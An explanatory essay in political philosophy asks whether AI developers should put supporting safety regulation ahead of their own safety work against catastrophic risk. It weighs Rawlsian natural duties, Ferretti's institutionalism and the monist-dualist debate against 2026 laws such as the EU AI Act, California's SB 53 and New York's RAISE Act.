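# Do AI developers owe support to governance institutions, or direct action against catastrophic risk?

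## What is the choice between supporting institutions and acting directly?

Companies that build advanced AI may owe the public two things, and philosophers and policy writers disagree about which comes first. One is to support public institutions by helping to create good rules for AI and obeying them. The other is to act directly by lowering the risk of catastrophe themselves, whatever the rules require. The disagreement extends an older argument in political philosophy about whether justice is a job for institutions or for each person who lives under them.

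Suppose a developer has just finished training a model and can legally release it today. Its safety staff believe that three more months of work would lower the chance of a catastrophe, though they cannot say exactly how much. By waiting, the developer would lose sales and perhaps its lead over a rival that has no duty to wait. Is the developer obliged to spend the three months on this work, to support a law that would require every developer to do so, or both?

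### The two duties

An institutional duty is a duty to obey, support, reform or help create public rules and the bodies that enforce them. The developer acts on it by backing the law, giving legislators honest evidence about how long such work takes, and obeying the law if it passes. A direct duty is a duty to bring about or protect something oneself, whether or not a public rule requires it. Here the developer acts on it by doing the work that lowers the risk of catastrophe. The same conduct can fulfil either duty. A developer that waits three months because a statute requires it to is performing an institutional duty, even though the risk falls by just as much as if it had chosen to wait without the statute.

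"Developer" here means a company that trains advanced general-purpose AI models, and the people who direct it, but not a hospital or bank that buys access to such a model. The company's engineers may have their own duties, such as speaking up, which need not match their employer's. "Catastrophic risk" means the chance that an AI system causes or enables harm on the scale of mass death, societal collapse or human extinction. Legislators have set a much lower threshold. New York's statute, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), sets it at more than fifty people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

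### What Rawls asks of individuals

Much of the case for institutional duties goes back to *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999), which asks what principles people would choose for their society if none of them knew what place they would occupy in it. Rawls applies those principles first to what he calls the basic structure, the system of major institutions that distributes rights and duties and determines how people share the advantages of cooperation. It includes the political constitution and the main economic and social arrangements. His examples include legal protection of freedom of thought, competitive markets, private property in the means of production and the monogamous family. He starts with these institutions because they shape people's prospects from birth, and nobody deserves their starting place.

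Rawls adds in *The Basic Structure as Subject* that a theory worked out for the basic structure has a certain primacy over the standards that suit other cases. But he warns in *A Theory of Justice* that the same principles may not work for the rules of private associations, and a company looks very much like one. He also admits that the edges of the basic structure are vague. Since he includes competitive markets in it, the laws under which AI developers compete plausibly belong to it too. Whether a developer could itself become part of it is much less clear.

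Principles for institutions do not yet tell any particular person what to do. Rawls makes the connection through natural duties, which people have whether or not they ever agreed to anything, and which they owe to persons generally. The most important of these for a theory of justice is the natural duty of justice. It has two parts:

- People must comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them, and do their share in them. The institutions need not be perfect; it is enough that they are as just as one can reasonably expect in the circumstances.
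- Where just arrangements do not exist, people must help to establish them, at least when the cost to themselves is not too high.

Only the second part has a proviso about cost, and the book words it in two ways. In one passage the duty holds when a person can act "without too much cost", and in a later one when he can act "with little cost". The difference could decide the three-month case. Backing a law takes a little staff time and testimony, but if the law passes, the developer that asked for it must also bear the large cost of the delay. Under the "little cost" wording, the developer could stop backing the law once the cost became serious. Under the other, it would have to show that the burden was excessive, which is harder when every rival would carry the same burden. The proviso also doesn't specify whether to measure cost against a person's means, which matters a good deal for a company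 with billions in revenue.

Rawls argues that the duty should bind even people who never signed up, because people will do their part in a shared scheme if they believe that others will do theirs. That belief is most fragile where it is dangerous to keep the rules while others break them, and Rawls gives disarmament as an example. Public institutions remove the temptation to shirk, and with it the suspicion that others are shirking. If only those who had accepted a scheme had a duty to comply, people would have to keep guessing who had accepted. The argument carries over to AI fairly easily, since a developer that waits alone has no assurance that its rivals will wait too, and an enforced law would provide some.

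He keeps the word "obligation" for ties that people take on voluntarily, such as by making a promise or winning an office. Those who have advanced their aims within a just system tend to acquire more of these ties, and this seems to apply to a company that has grown rich under stable contract and property law. But the reference entry *Natural duty of justice* (2014) points out that duties that come with a job do not necessarily have moral force, because the institutions and positions behind them may be indefensible. An executive therefore cannot settle the three-month case just by citing a duty to shareholders.

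The natural duty of justice is one of several natural duties in Rawls's theory. He also lists duties not to harm or injure others, not to cause unnecessary suffering, and to help people in need or jeopardy when the helper can do so without excessive risk or loss. Another is the duty of mutual respect, which includes being ready to give reasons for one's actions to people whose interests they materially affect. These duties apply even if no institution has defined their content. So anyone who relies on Rawls's theory for a duty to support institutions must also accept some direct duties.

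It matters which duty covers the three months. If the extra work is a kind of aid, the developer's losses count, and if they would be very large, doing the work might be admirable but not required. If early release would itself harm people, the theory makes no exemption for large losses. Rawls finds it plausible that duties not to harm weigh more than duties to do good, where the two can be told apart. Beyond that he offers no general ranking, and he says he does not know how to settle conflicts between natural duties, or whether a systematic solution exists. He calls the duty of justice the most important natural duty only from the standpoint of a theory of justice, which does not show that building institutions takes priority over preventing deaths.

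### What the law requires of the largest developers

The three-month case assumes that the law permits the release. In December 2026 that is a realistic assumption, with some qualification for Europe.

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the amending law of July 2026 delayed the rules on high-risk AI systems but not those on general-purpose models. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its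 access to the market, and fine the provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after these powers took effect.

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, describes the states as filling the gap. Three states have laws aimed at the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its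 heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those developers must also send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of their models, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect in 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes it as similar to California's law but with independent compliance audits, which begin in 2028.

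New York caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the revenue that puts a company in the top category.

All three state laws leave the central decision with the developer. The RAISE Act requires a large developer's framework to address risk assessment, mitigation, deployment decisions, outside evaluation and the security of the model's weights, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The developer writes the content, and none of the duties above sets a level of risk at which it must hold a model back or a number of months it must spend on testing. It can publish its framework, file its reports, run the tests it promised, and still release the model with the three months' work undone. If it had promised more, the law might hold it to that promise, which gives a cautious legal department some reason to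 promise less. Illinois' auditors will be able to check whether a developer complied, but they will not set the standard.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a respectable case for this design, calling mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But transparency is limited here too. Bot Mutiny notes that New York exempts the incident reports from its public records law, so outsiders will often be unable to judge how a developer has used its freedom.

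The European gap is narrower because a regulator can restrict a model, but it first has to find out that there is a problem. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check. The groups are campaigning for tougher enforcement, so they have reason to stress this weakness. Still, in November the Commission itself was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had and where these had affected the EU.

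### Where the duties part

The two duties often require the same act. A developer that reports an incident promptly complies with the law and helps others contain the fault. Giving outside evaluators access may uncover a danger, and it also teaches a public body what to look for. In the three-month case, the developer could do the work, publish what it learned, and use the results to argue for the law. Neither duty forbids this, so anyone who says the developer owes only one of them needs to explain why. The duties require different acts in three situations.

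The few people who best understand a model's dangers can spend the next three months working on the model or helping a public body draft a law that sets a standard for all developers. Suppose work on the model would lower the chance of catastrophe by *d*, and the law would achieve the same reduction at each of *n* similar developers. If the experts' help would raise the law's chance of passing by *q*, direct work gains *d* and work on the law gains about *q* × *n* × *d*. With five developers, helping with the law reduces risk more only if it raises the law's chance of passing by more than 20 percentage points.

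That calculation assumes that everyone obeys the law and that the law takes effect in time. The second assumption is doubtful. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, nine months before it takes effect, and the model in the example would have been on sale throughout those months. But a law also applies to later models, which the calculation leaves out. Philosophers disagree about whether a developer should choose by this sort of calculation. Monists, who hold that the same basic principles govern institutions and personal conduct, find it more natural than dualists, who think the principles differ.

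Where no rule exists, a developer has nothing to comply with, and only the second part of the natural duty of justice applies, with its proviso about cost. US federal law is the obvious example. A House bill called the FRONTIER Act would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists it as one of many proposals. Someone who recognises only an institutional duty would tell the developer to support a bill of this kind, and would leave the release to the developer's judgement in the meantime. A defender of direct duties would say that the developer owes the three months now.

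Support for a law can mean opposite things depending on which version a developer backs. The bill's text would bar states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand. A developer that lobbied for the first version would be supporting an institution, but might also be preventing states from requiring more of it.

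**Rules the developer could exceed.** This is the three-month case as it would stand in California today, or in New York from January. The developer has met every requirement and could still do more, at a commercial cost. Under a division of moral labour, in which institutions secure justice while firms follow the rules and otherwise pursue their own ends, the developer has done its part, and the public decides how much safety to demand. A defender of direct duties replies that the developer's staff have examined this model, which the legislature never did, and think it needs three more months. A voluntary agreement among rivals might make the choice easier by getting several of them to wait together. Without one, the developer must decide whether what its staff know gives it a duty that the statute does not.

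## Why might supporting institutions come first?

A developer that meets every legal requirement but skips the three extra months has a better defence than self-interest. It can argue that private companies should not decide how much safety the public gets, and that societies have institutions to do that. Political philosophers developed this defence long before anyone applied it to AI.

### The division of moral labour

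In Rawls's version, every sale, loan and inheritance in an economy can be honest, and over several generations the results can still add up to an unfair society in which a few families own most of what everyone else needs. Nobody did anything wrong, and nobody could have prevented the outcome alone. The tax system and other institutions can correct it, and while they do, people can pursue their own ends, trusting that "the necessary corrections to preserve background justice are being made" elsewhere, as Rawls writes. Thomas Ferretti, who teaches business ethics at the University of Greenwich, quotes this passage in Justice Everywhere's *Public-private collaboration in the governance of AI*, a summary of his own work. On his account, individuals and businesses mainly have to maintain just institutions and follow the rules, for example by voting, paying taxes and stopping at red lights.

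Risk from AI could build up in much the same way. Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and each release independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Each developer might persuade itself that a risk of this size is tolerable. But the chance that at least one of the twenty releases causes a catastrophe is about 2% a year, which is much harder to defend, and no single developer controls that total.

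Thomas Nagel argues that the corrections have to come from the state, because only the state can coordinate and coerce people on the scale that justice requires (as reported in Williams 2018, *Ranking Agents of Justice*). Samuel Scheffler, in a 2005 symposium with Munoz-Dardé, calls the division of moral labour a strategy for accommodating diverse values. On his account, people care about equality, but they also care about their families, friends and projects, and they would have little room for these if they had to correct society's injustices in every decision. Munoz-Dardé (2005), in *Equality and Division*, replies by questioning whether equality has value in itself. We don't need to settle that dispute to address catastrophic risk, since egalitarians and their critics have the same reason to prevent mass death.

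Scheffler also says that the division is not a defense of economic self-interest, which separates it from Milton Friedman's view of business. In "The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits", published in *The New York Times* in September 1970, Friedman argued that executives work for a company's owners and should generally make them as much money as possible, within the law and ethical custom. He thought that an executive who spends company money on social causes is in effect levying a tax that no voter approved. *When Doing Your Job Produces Harm*, from the management newsletter The Head Office, credits the essay with defining corporate ethics for half a century.

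That complaint about unelected executives shares much with Ferretti's own argument, but the two views differ over what a company owes to the rules themselves. Under Friedman's formula, a company must obey them. Under the division of moral labour, a company may concentrate on profit because institutions are correcting for injustice, so it must also help to maintain those institutions. A developer that lobbied against a good safety law to protect its revenue would be weakening the institutions that justify its focus on profit.

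### Ferretti's case for regulation

Ferretti (2022), in *An institutionalist approach to AI ethics*, argues that in many cases government regulation is "in principle (if not yet in practice)" the best way to secure the ethical development of AI. His three arguments concern legitimacy, compliance and efficiency.

The argument from legitimacy starts from the fact that people in plural societies disagree about the proper uses of AI. In *The Ethics and Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Ferretti therefore wants the principles for its use to come from decision procedures that everyone could agree on. He also wants the public to be able to check afterwards how companies and officials apply them. He thinks governments can provide both because they can make controversial decisions democratically and offer more publicity, transparency and accountability than private companies.

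Ferretti's example is content moderation at Facebook. The company uses neural networks to screen every post and picture and remove those classified as terrorist propaganda, fake news, harassment or hate speech. If it removes material that people do not widely agree is harmful, it may undermine free speech, and its size makes the damage much worse. Ferretti concludes that the principles of moderation should perhaps come from a legitimate public procedure. Two law professors, Elkin-Koren and Perel (2023), support him, arguing that when AI governs speech without democratic contestation, the public cannot check which values the system contains.

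The argument from compliance is that principles do little good unless people reliably follow them. Governments can use coercion more safely than private bodies, so they can secure lasting compliance. Ferretti mentions privacy protection as a case where this matters.

One argument for supporting institutions first is that governments can act more efficiently, because they can gather information and coordinate action centrally. This argument concerns the economic effects of AI. If automation puts some people out of work, a government can pay unemployment benefits, fund retraining and invest in the labour market. An AI company acting alone could do little of this.

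Ferretti uses these arguments to rank what companies should do. Where adequate regulation exists, they should obey it. Where it does not, their first-best course is to improve public institutions and regulation by helping to make governments more legitimate, supporting the rapid adoption of binding laws for the whole industry, and giving lawmakers the information they need. Self-regulation is second-best, and permissible only when the first-best course is impossible. He warns that private efforts to reach the same goals by inferior means will delay justice at best and sustain injustice at worst. Whether a developer's own restraint delays legislation is partly a factual question about politics.

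### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

Moderation, privacy and unemployment are quite different from catastrophic risk, and Ferretti's arguments do not all apply to it equally well. The argument from legitimacy looks weak at first. People disagree about what counts as hate speech, but almost everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe, so a developer that tries to prevent one hardly seems to be imposing a controversial value.

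The agreement ends when someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and what is worth giving up to reduce it. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. Suppose the model would speed up medical research, and delaying it by three months would lead to a similar number of deaths. Some people would consider the two options equally bad. Others would give extinction far more weight, because it would also prevent every future life. Still others would put patients who are ill now ahead of a risk that the developer's staff cannot measure. Choosing between these views is a political decision, and a company's safety team has no mandate to make it.

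But the company's sales team has no mandate either. If the developer releases the model, it chooses a level of risk for people it never consulted, and if it waits, it chooses a delay for its customers and those patients. The argument from legitimacy applies to both choices, so it cannot by itself favour release.

Delaying a product also differs from Facebook's moderation. A platform that removes a post stops somebody from speaking in a place where much public debate happens, while a developer that holds back a new product for three months takes away nothing people already had. Safety measures that control what customers can do with a model are more like moderation. A model that refuses all questions about viruses may hinder vaccine researchers as well as terrorists, and a public body has a better claim than the developer to decide what the model should refuse.

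This distinction also helps answer a stronger version of the worry. Lechterman's *AI Governance and the Institutional Division of Labor* describes a traditional view that a developer's efforts to regulate itself may even be "an illegitimate privatization of public responsibilities". That complaint is reasonable when a company writes rules for how AI should reshape public life, but it fits poorly when a company spends longer testing its own model.

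Much of the argument from legitimacy still holds. If a developer's staff thought a release carried a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, the developer should stop without waiting for a vote, because no plausible public standard would allow that risk. At one in a trillion, it could probably go ahead. Between those extremes, reasonable legislatures might choose differently, so the developer should rely on its own standard only until there is a public one.

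A developer's stopgap can still draw on public input. Ferretti's examples of legitimate procedures include the Montreal Declaration, a set of principles for responsible AI, and consultations led by UNESCO, neither of which has the force of law. Similarly, a developer could adopt a risk threshold that a public agency or a citizens' assembly had recommended, even if no law yet required it.

### A law binds rivals too

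The compliance argument carries over much better. In the example of the twenty releases, a developer that halves the risk from its own four models reduces the yearly chance of catastrophe from about 2% to 1.8%. A law that makes all five developers do the same reduces it to about 1%. The law also gives each developer the assurance that Rawls thought people needed.

The record of voluntary codes gives the argument some support. Floridi (2021), in *From self-regulation to legal compliance*, was already announcing the end of the era of self-regulation. Maclure and Morin-Martel (2025), in *AI Ethics' Institutional Turn*, observe that public bodies, companies and NGOs have adopted a great many non-binding AI codes, which seem to have done little to improve practice inside the organisations that build AI. They propose that AI ethics should put the design of institutions ahead of teaching principles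 to individual practitioners. They also argue that binding law gives organisations a motive to act on very general principles and helps to settle what those principles mean. For example, a developer could work out whether it needs the three months from a statute that specified which tests a model must pass, but not from a code that only promises "safe" models.

The other half of Maclure and Morin-Martel's proposal concerns how organisations make decisions. A developer could, for example, give its safety staff the authority to postpone a release, so that the decision no longer depends on an executive's conscientiousness. This is institutional design, but the developer can do it itself without waiting for a law. Maclure and Morin-Martel would add that such arrangements need binding law behind them to be effective, presumably because a company could abolish a veto it had created.

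Law secures compliance only if companies have good reason to fear breaking it. New York's fines are unlikely to outweigh three months of sales for a leading model. A law also can't do much about a rival outside its reach. These are reasons to want better laws, and Ferretti could easily accept them, since he defends adequate regulation rather than whatever is in force.

A more serious problem is that the argument concerns only companies that would not act without coercion, so it gives a willing developer no reason to hold back. The reduction from 2% to 1.8% is worth having even if nobody else joins in, provided that rivals do not respond to the delay by taking more risks. Safety testing is unlike driving on the left, which is useless or dangerous until everyone does it.

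### Developers know more about their own models

Ferretti's case is weakest on efficiency. A government can pool information about unemployment across a whole economy, which no company could match. But in the three-month case, the developer holds most of the relevant information. Its staff know how the model behaved in testing, which repairs they tried and which failed. Legislators know what the developer reports, and even the European Commission has had to ask for incident figures. Ferretti partly concedes this in the ranking by asking companies to supply the information that lawmakers need.

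A regulator can learn things that no single developer knows. If three developers each report a minor fault of the same kind, only a body that receives all three reports can see the pattern. A regulator could also spare five companies the expense of separately inventing the same test. Efficiency is therefore one argument for a public body that collects reports, shares what it learns and sets a common standard.

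That argument still leaves developers with the large job of finding and repairing the faults in their models before release, since usually only they have both the access and the expertise. If only a developer's own engineers have seen a fault, waiting for instructions would leave it unrepaired, because nobody outside the company knows about it.

Central coordination may also be too slow. Part of its attraction is that it avoids muddle and duplication, but it takes time to arrange, and a model may reach millions of users before a legislature has finished its hearings. Ferretti recognizes this problem and asks companies to support *rapid* adoption of binding legislation, but his request cannot ensure that the legislation passes quickly.

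### When the state is weak or unjust

Onora O'Neill objects more generally to the view that states are the primary agents of justice. Williams explains that primary agents can determine how a society turns principles of justice into institutions. Everyone else is a secondary agent, who contributes to justice mainly by conforming to the state's just requirements. O'Neill (2001), in *Agents of Justice*, argues that this view runs into difficulty when states are unjust or weak, and that philosophers have paid too little attention to weak states. O'Neill (2012), in *Global justice*, says that many theories assume, without sufficient argument, that states must be the primary agents. She also rejects the idea that companies must be selfish bystanders. Williams quotes her as saying that they have many aims and can throw "their considerable weight" towards greater justice, the status quo or greater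 injustice.

O'Neill is writing about global justice, and the United States and the European Union are not weak states in any ordinary sense. But a powerful state can still be weak on one subject. A government with a large army and an efficient tax authority may have very few people who can judge whether a new AI model is dangerous. Simon Caney, another political philosopher Williams discusses, suggests treating primary and secondary agency as roles that people and organisations play in particular circumstances, rather than as fixed types. On that view, a developer could be a secondary agent on privacy, where it has a settled law to obey, and closer to a primary agent on a danger that no public body has yet examined.

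It also matters why the state has not acted. If it lacks expertise, a developer can help by lending some. If legislators have understood the danger, debated it fairly and decided that more safety would require too great a sacrifice, the state has not failed in the same way, and a developer that dislikes the result cannot simply take its place. The developer may still hold its own model back, but it could not claim public authority for the standard it applies to itself. Probably neither reason fully explains most missing AI laws, since legislatures also run out of time, disagree about details and listen to lobbyists.

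Ferretti replies to O'Neill, and to Liam Murphy, who doubts that institutions should have moral principles of their own. Ferretti says that his three arguments remain convincing and show that governments are, in principle, the best agents of justice. He accepts that where governments are unfair, absent or ineffective, companies should take on responsibilities beyond obeying the law. Even then, he thinks their top priority is to improve the government.

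O'Neill might accept much of this. Williams reports that O'Neill regards states as indispensable and as the best primary agents available, although they quite often do badly. Ferretti's reply compares companies with governments as they could be, but the developer in the three-month case has to compare itself with the government it has during those months. If a future regulator would make this decision better, that is a good reason to help build it, but that doesn't mean the developer should decide today as if the regulator already existed.

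### May a developer run the risk while it waits for a law?

Suppose the developer follows Ferretti's advice. It backs a strong federal bill and sends its best people to explain the dangers to Congress, but releases the model without three months of voluntary testing. Read literally, his ranking seems to support this. Self-regulation is permissible only when improving public institutions is not possible, and a rich company can nearly always do something to improve them. On this reading, the developer would be wrong to do the testing while the bill was pending, which is very hard to believe.

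Ferretti probably doesn't mean it, since he writes in the same summary that until regulation catches up, businesses "seem to have no choice but to self-regulate". A more charitable reading of his ranking is that when the same people or money could go to either better regulation or self-regulation, regulation should get them first. This matters when only a few experts understand a danger and they can't work on both. It matters much less for deciding when to release a model, because a company can testify for a bill and hold back a model in the same week.

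Neither reading permits the developer to take a serious risk. The ranking compares two ways of making society more just, and releasing a dangerous model is not one of them. Someone who accepts the ranking can also accept the other natural duties on Rawls's list, including the duty not to harm others, and those duties still apply while a legislature deliberates.

Williams imagines people trapped in a burning building while a small crowd gathers outside. If there is a firefighter, the others should normally let him go in first, because rescue is his role and he has the training. If he needs help or never arrives, the crowd will look to whoever is strongest or has some emergency training. But if they learn that one of them helped start the fire, they may well push that person to the front. Williams uses the example to argue that having contributed to a harm is a stronger ground for responsibility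 than being able to remedy it.

Hickey, Meijers and colleagues (2021), in *The agents of justice*, make a related distinction between agents who may be responsible for justice because of their role or capacity and those who may be responsible because they contributed to a past injustice or benefited from one. They note that charities in many countries give food to the poor, although most theories of justice make this the government's job. A food bank that closes for lack of money did not cause the hunger it was relieving, whereas the AI developer would be the source of the danger it was leaving to the government and would be earning money from the release. The developer's responsibility would therefore be of the second kind, except that the harm has not happened yet.

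The developer still needs some standard of acceptable risk in the meantime, and institutionalists can argue that it should lean toward waiting. If the developer waits, the public can later decide that the risk was acceptable and the model can go on sale, but if it releases the model and a catastrophe follows, the public may never get to decide. Respect for democratic decisions therefore gives the developer a reason to keep the decision open. That reason has limits, because delay can also do permanent harm, for instance to patients who die before a treatment arrives. A company that withheld every useful model until Congress acted would also be making a very large public decision by itself. Holding back one model for three months of testing is a much smaller decision.

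## Does a duty to build institutions differ from a duty to pursue their aims?

Ferretti would put better regulation ahead of self-regulation when both need the same people or money. Whether he is right depends on why a developer should support institutions. If a safety law matters only because it prevents deaths, a developer that could prevent more deaths another way has no obvious reason to support the law instead. But if supporting just institutions is a separate duty, the developer may owe that support even when its money would save more lives elsewhere.

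This question is roughly the one that monists and dualists dispute. *Dualism, Incentives and the Demands of Rawlsian Justice* (Farrelly 2005) defines dualism as the view that designing institutions and deciding how to behave are two practical problems that need different kinds of basic principle. Rawls, its most influential defender, proposes two principles of justice for the basic structure and a list of natural duties for people. Monists think that one set of principles is enough for both problems.

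Monism is a claim about basic principles, so a monist can want judges to ignore their friends' interests and shopkeepers to favour regular customers, as long as one underlying principle explains both rules. Monists can therefore accept a division of moral labour, but they disagree with dualists about what justifies it and what people should do when it breaks down.

### Murphy's argument

Murphy (1998), in *Institutions and the Demands of Justice*, holds that courts, taxes and welfare offices matter to justice because of what they do for people, such as relieving suffering or reducing inequality. He accepts that it usually makes sense to leave most of this work to institutions, because that reduces the burden of justice on each person. But he regards this as a practical advantage that doesn't create a second set of basic principles, since the original aims still explain why the arrangement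 is worth having.

On Murphy's view, people share the aims of their institutions. This makes little visible difference while the institutions work well, since paying taxes and obeying the law may be the best contribution most people can make. But when just institutions are missing or defective, or many people do not do their part, Murphy argues that people who concentrate only on reform will often achieve less than they could by acting directly. Justice requires them to use the most efficient means available, and promoting institutions is one of several. A person who could relieve more suffering directly therefore has no reason of justice to work through institutions instead.

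Murphy also considers whether institutions deserve a special status because people are causally involved in what their institutions do, or because democratic institutions have a legitimacy that private action lacks. He replies that both reasons would make moral requirements change abruptly in implausible places. Suppose a developer could prevent a hundred expected deaths either by repairing its model or by getting a law passed that forces it to make the same repair. A strict institutionalist would have to say that the law is very much a matter of justice and the voluntary repair is not, even though the same repair saves the same people.

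Rawls's defenders can reject the starting point. *Institutions and Social Justice*, a 2004 dissertation from the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Cohen and Murphy misunderstand how the principles for institutions and the principles for individuals fit together. It connects Rawls's focus on institutions with his idea of society as a fair system of cooperation among free and equal people. On this reading, Rawls asks which terms of cooperation are fair, rather than starting with a goal, such as less inequality, and choosing institutions as a means to it. Similarly, the rules of chess can be judged fair or unfair without considering whether they produce a particular score.

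That answer works well for income but much less well for catastrophic risk. A law that requires safety testing is a tool for making models safer, and nobody would want one that didn't make any model safer. So Murphy's first step is hard to deny when applied to catastrophic risk, even though it is open to dispute as an account of distributive justice.

### One budget, two ways to spend it

In a hypothetical case, four developers each contribute one percentage point to a 4% annual risk of catastrophe. One of them has a safety budget that can fund only one project. It could improve its own safeguards, which would cut its contribution from 1.0 to 0.8 percentage points. Or it could support a law that would cut the industry's risk from 4% to 2%. The law has a 10% chance of passing with the developer's help and no chance without it.

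Each project lowers the expected risk of a catastrophe next year by 0.2 percentage points. The law is a gamble that leaves people with a 90% chance of facing a 4% risk and a 10% chance of facing a 2% risk. Their overall risk is therefore 3.8%, the same as if the developer bought the safeguards. A monist whose only aim is to lower the risk would be indifferent between the two projects.

| Chance that the law passes | Expected cut from supporting it | Expected cut from safeguards | This monist's choice |
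|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 points | 0.2 points | Safeguards |
| 10% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points | Either |
| 20% | 0.4 points | 0.2 points | The law |

The answer also depends on the period the monist considers. If the law would last three years and the safeguards would protect people for only one, the law's expected benefit over the three years is about 0.3 points even with a 5% chance of passing, and the monist should support it after all. But the developer knows less about the law's chance of passing than about any other number in the table, and a company that finds its own safeguards expensive can easily raise its estimate from 8% to 12%.

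A dualist need not follow these swings. In Rawls's theory, helping to establish just arrangements is one of several natural duties. When the law's chance of passing falls from 20% to 5%, the developer can expect its support to achieve less, but its fair share of the work of getting a law passed may not change. It could give the same testimony and staff time in both cases, and spend on safeguards whatever its duty not to harm requires. Dualists may still take chances of success into account, and dualism doesn't oblige anyone to keep supporting a hopeless bill.

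A developer that always put the law first would sometimes reduce risk by less than it could. At 5%, it would give up a 0.2-point cut in risk for an expected cut of 0.1 points. If a catastrophe would kill a million people, the difference amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, and a monist can fairly ask how putting the law first benefited those people.

The monist has an awkward case too. If the law has only a 20% chance of succeeding, this monist still spends the whole sum on it and leaves the developer's own models as dangerous as they were. Most of us would tell a driver with worn brakes to fix them rather than give the repair money to a campaign for compulsory vehicle inspections, even if the campaign might be expected to save more lives.

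Murphy (2000) argues in *Moral demands in nonideal theory* that a duty of beneficence, or helping others with one's own resources, never requires more of a person than it would if everyone complied. On this view, a developer would not have to make up for rivals who do nothing. This may settle how much a developer has to give, but not how it should use those resources. The limit also applies to helping people, and a developer that makes its own product less dangerous may not be doing that.

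### Pogge's reply

Thomas Pogge's "On the Site of Distributive Justice" (2000) replies to Murphy and to G. A. Cohen, who argues that people who accept a principle of justice must also follow it in their own economic choices. Pogge later applied the same defence to global justice in *Cosmopolitanism*. He reconstructs the monists' complaint as two inferences: if institutions ought to promote a goal, the goal must be valuable, and if it is valuable, companies and individuals ought to promote it too.

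Pogge thinks that both inferences fail. A defence lawyer ought to aim at getting the client acquitted, guilty or not, even though that acquittal isn't ultimately important. Punishing all of the guilty and nobody else is important, but courts may achieve that best if the defence lawyer doesn't aim at it. Similarly, a tax code is good at reducing inequality, while customers, workers and managers are bad at it. It may make sense to leave the whole job to the tax code and ask people only to support it politically and comply with it.

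Pogge's argument works where somebody else is doing the job. A defence lawyer can concentrate on acquittal because there is also a prosecutor and a judge. But there may be no official examining a developer's model, and the developer's own staff are best placed to find its faults, so the argument does little to support leaving the testing to governments. Murphy could accept most of it anyway, since Pogge defends the division of labour by pointing to its results.

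Pogge then criticizes monism. If monists want everyone to consciously pursue one common goal, a mother would have to care as much about other people's children as about her own, and he finds it morally offensive to try to make mothers like that. Monists can avoid this by letting each person and institution have whatever aims would together serve the common goal best. A mother may then love her own children, but only because her love contributes to a more just world, or at least doesn't harm it. If some other arrangement would serve the goal better, monism would require people to re-engineer families, art and sport accordingly. Pogge calls these implications "rather totalitarian".

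They are a good reason not to apply monism to family life. But a company that sells AI models has no family, and it isn't offensive to ask it to care impartially about the strangers its product might kill. Its employees and owners do have families and projects of their own, but they can pursue these without releasing the model three months early. So the strongest argument against monism as a complete theory of morality gives a developer very little help.

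He also describes monism as broadly consequentialist, in that monists judge everything by how well it serves a single standard. Murphy's case for using the most efficient means fits that description. But a monist could hold that the same basic principles bind governments and companies without thinking that those principles require only the promotion of good outcomes. One principle might forbid imposing serious risks on people without adequate justification. A monist who accepted it could tell the driver to fix his brakes, and the developer to make its own models acceptably safe even when the law has a 20% chance.

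### Does dualism make a developer's duties lighter?

Pogge's version of dualism does not require less of developers, although a developer might like dualism because it seems to. He recognises that people who want to reform unjust institutions may be unable to change anything, and he says that those who contribute to the institutions or profit from them then have a compensatory duty to work to protect some of the victims. He is writing about global poverty, and his examples include trade rules and the patents that keep cheap medicines from poor patients. If he is right, a developer that profits from inadequate safety rules could not excuse itself on the grounds that the bill it favours has no chance of passing, because the bill's poor prospects would strengthen the developer's reasons for protecting people directly.

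In *Against Moderate Morality*, Berkey (2012) defends a principle he calls "Injustice entails Obligations", which says that people in an unjust situation are together subject to requirements that would make it just if everyone met them. He concludes that institutionalism, which applies principles of justice directly only to institutions, cannot keep the demands on well-off people as modest as most of them suppose, because someone has to do the work of getting from bad institutions to good ones.

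Pogge's first defence of dualism is that people who live under the same institutions need to agree morally on how to design them, but can still disagree about friendship, family life and how to run a religious organisation. Rawls made such agreement central to his later work, where he presented justice as a "political conception", one that people with very different moral and religious outlooks could all accept. Farrelly argues that defending dualism has a different drawback, because Rawlsians who want to save it from Murphy and Cohen must give up the political conception and return to *A Theory of Justice*, which contains more of a general moral view. He says dualism is viable only if its defenders emphasise both of its halves.

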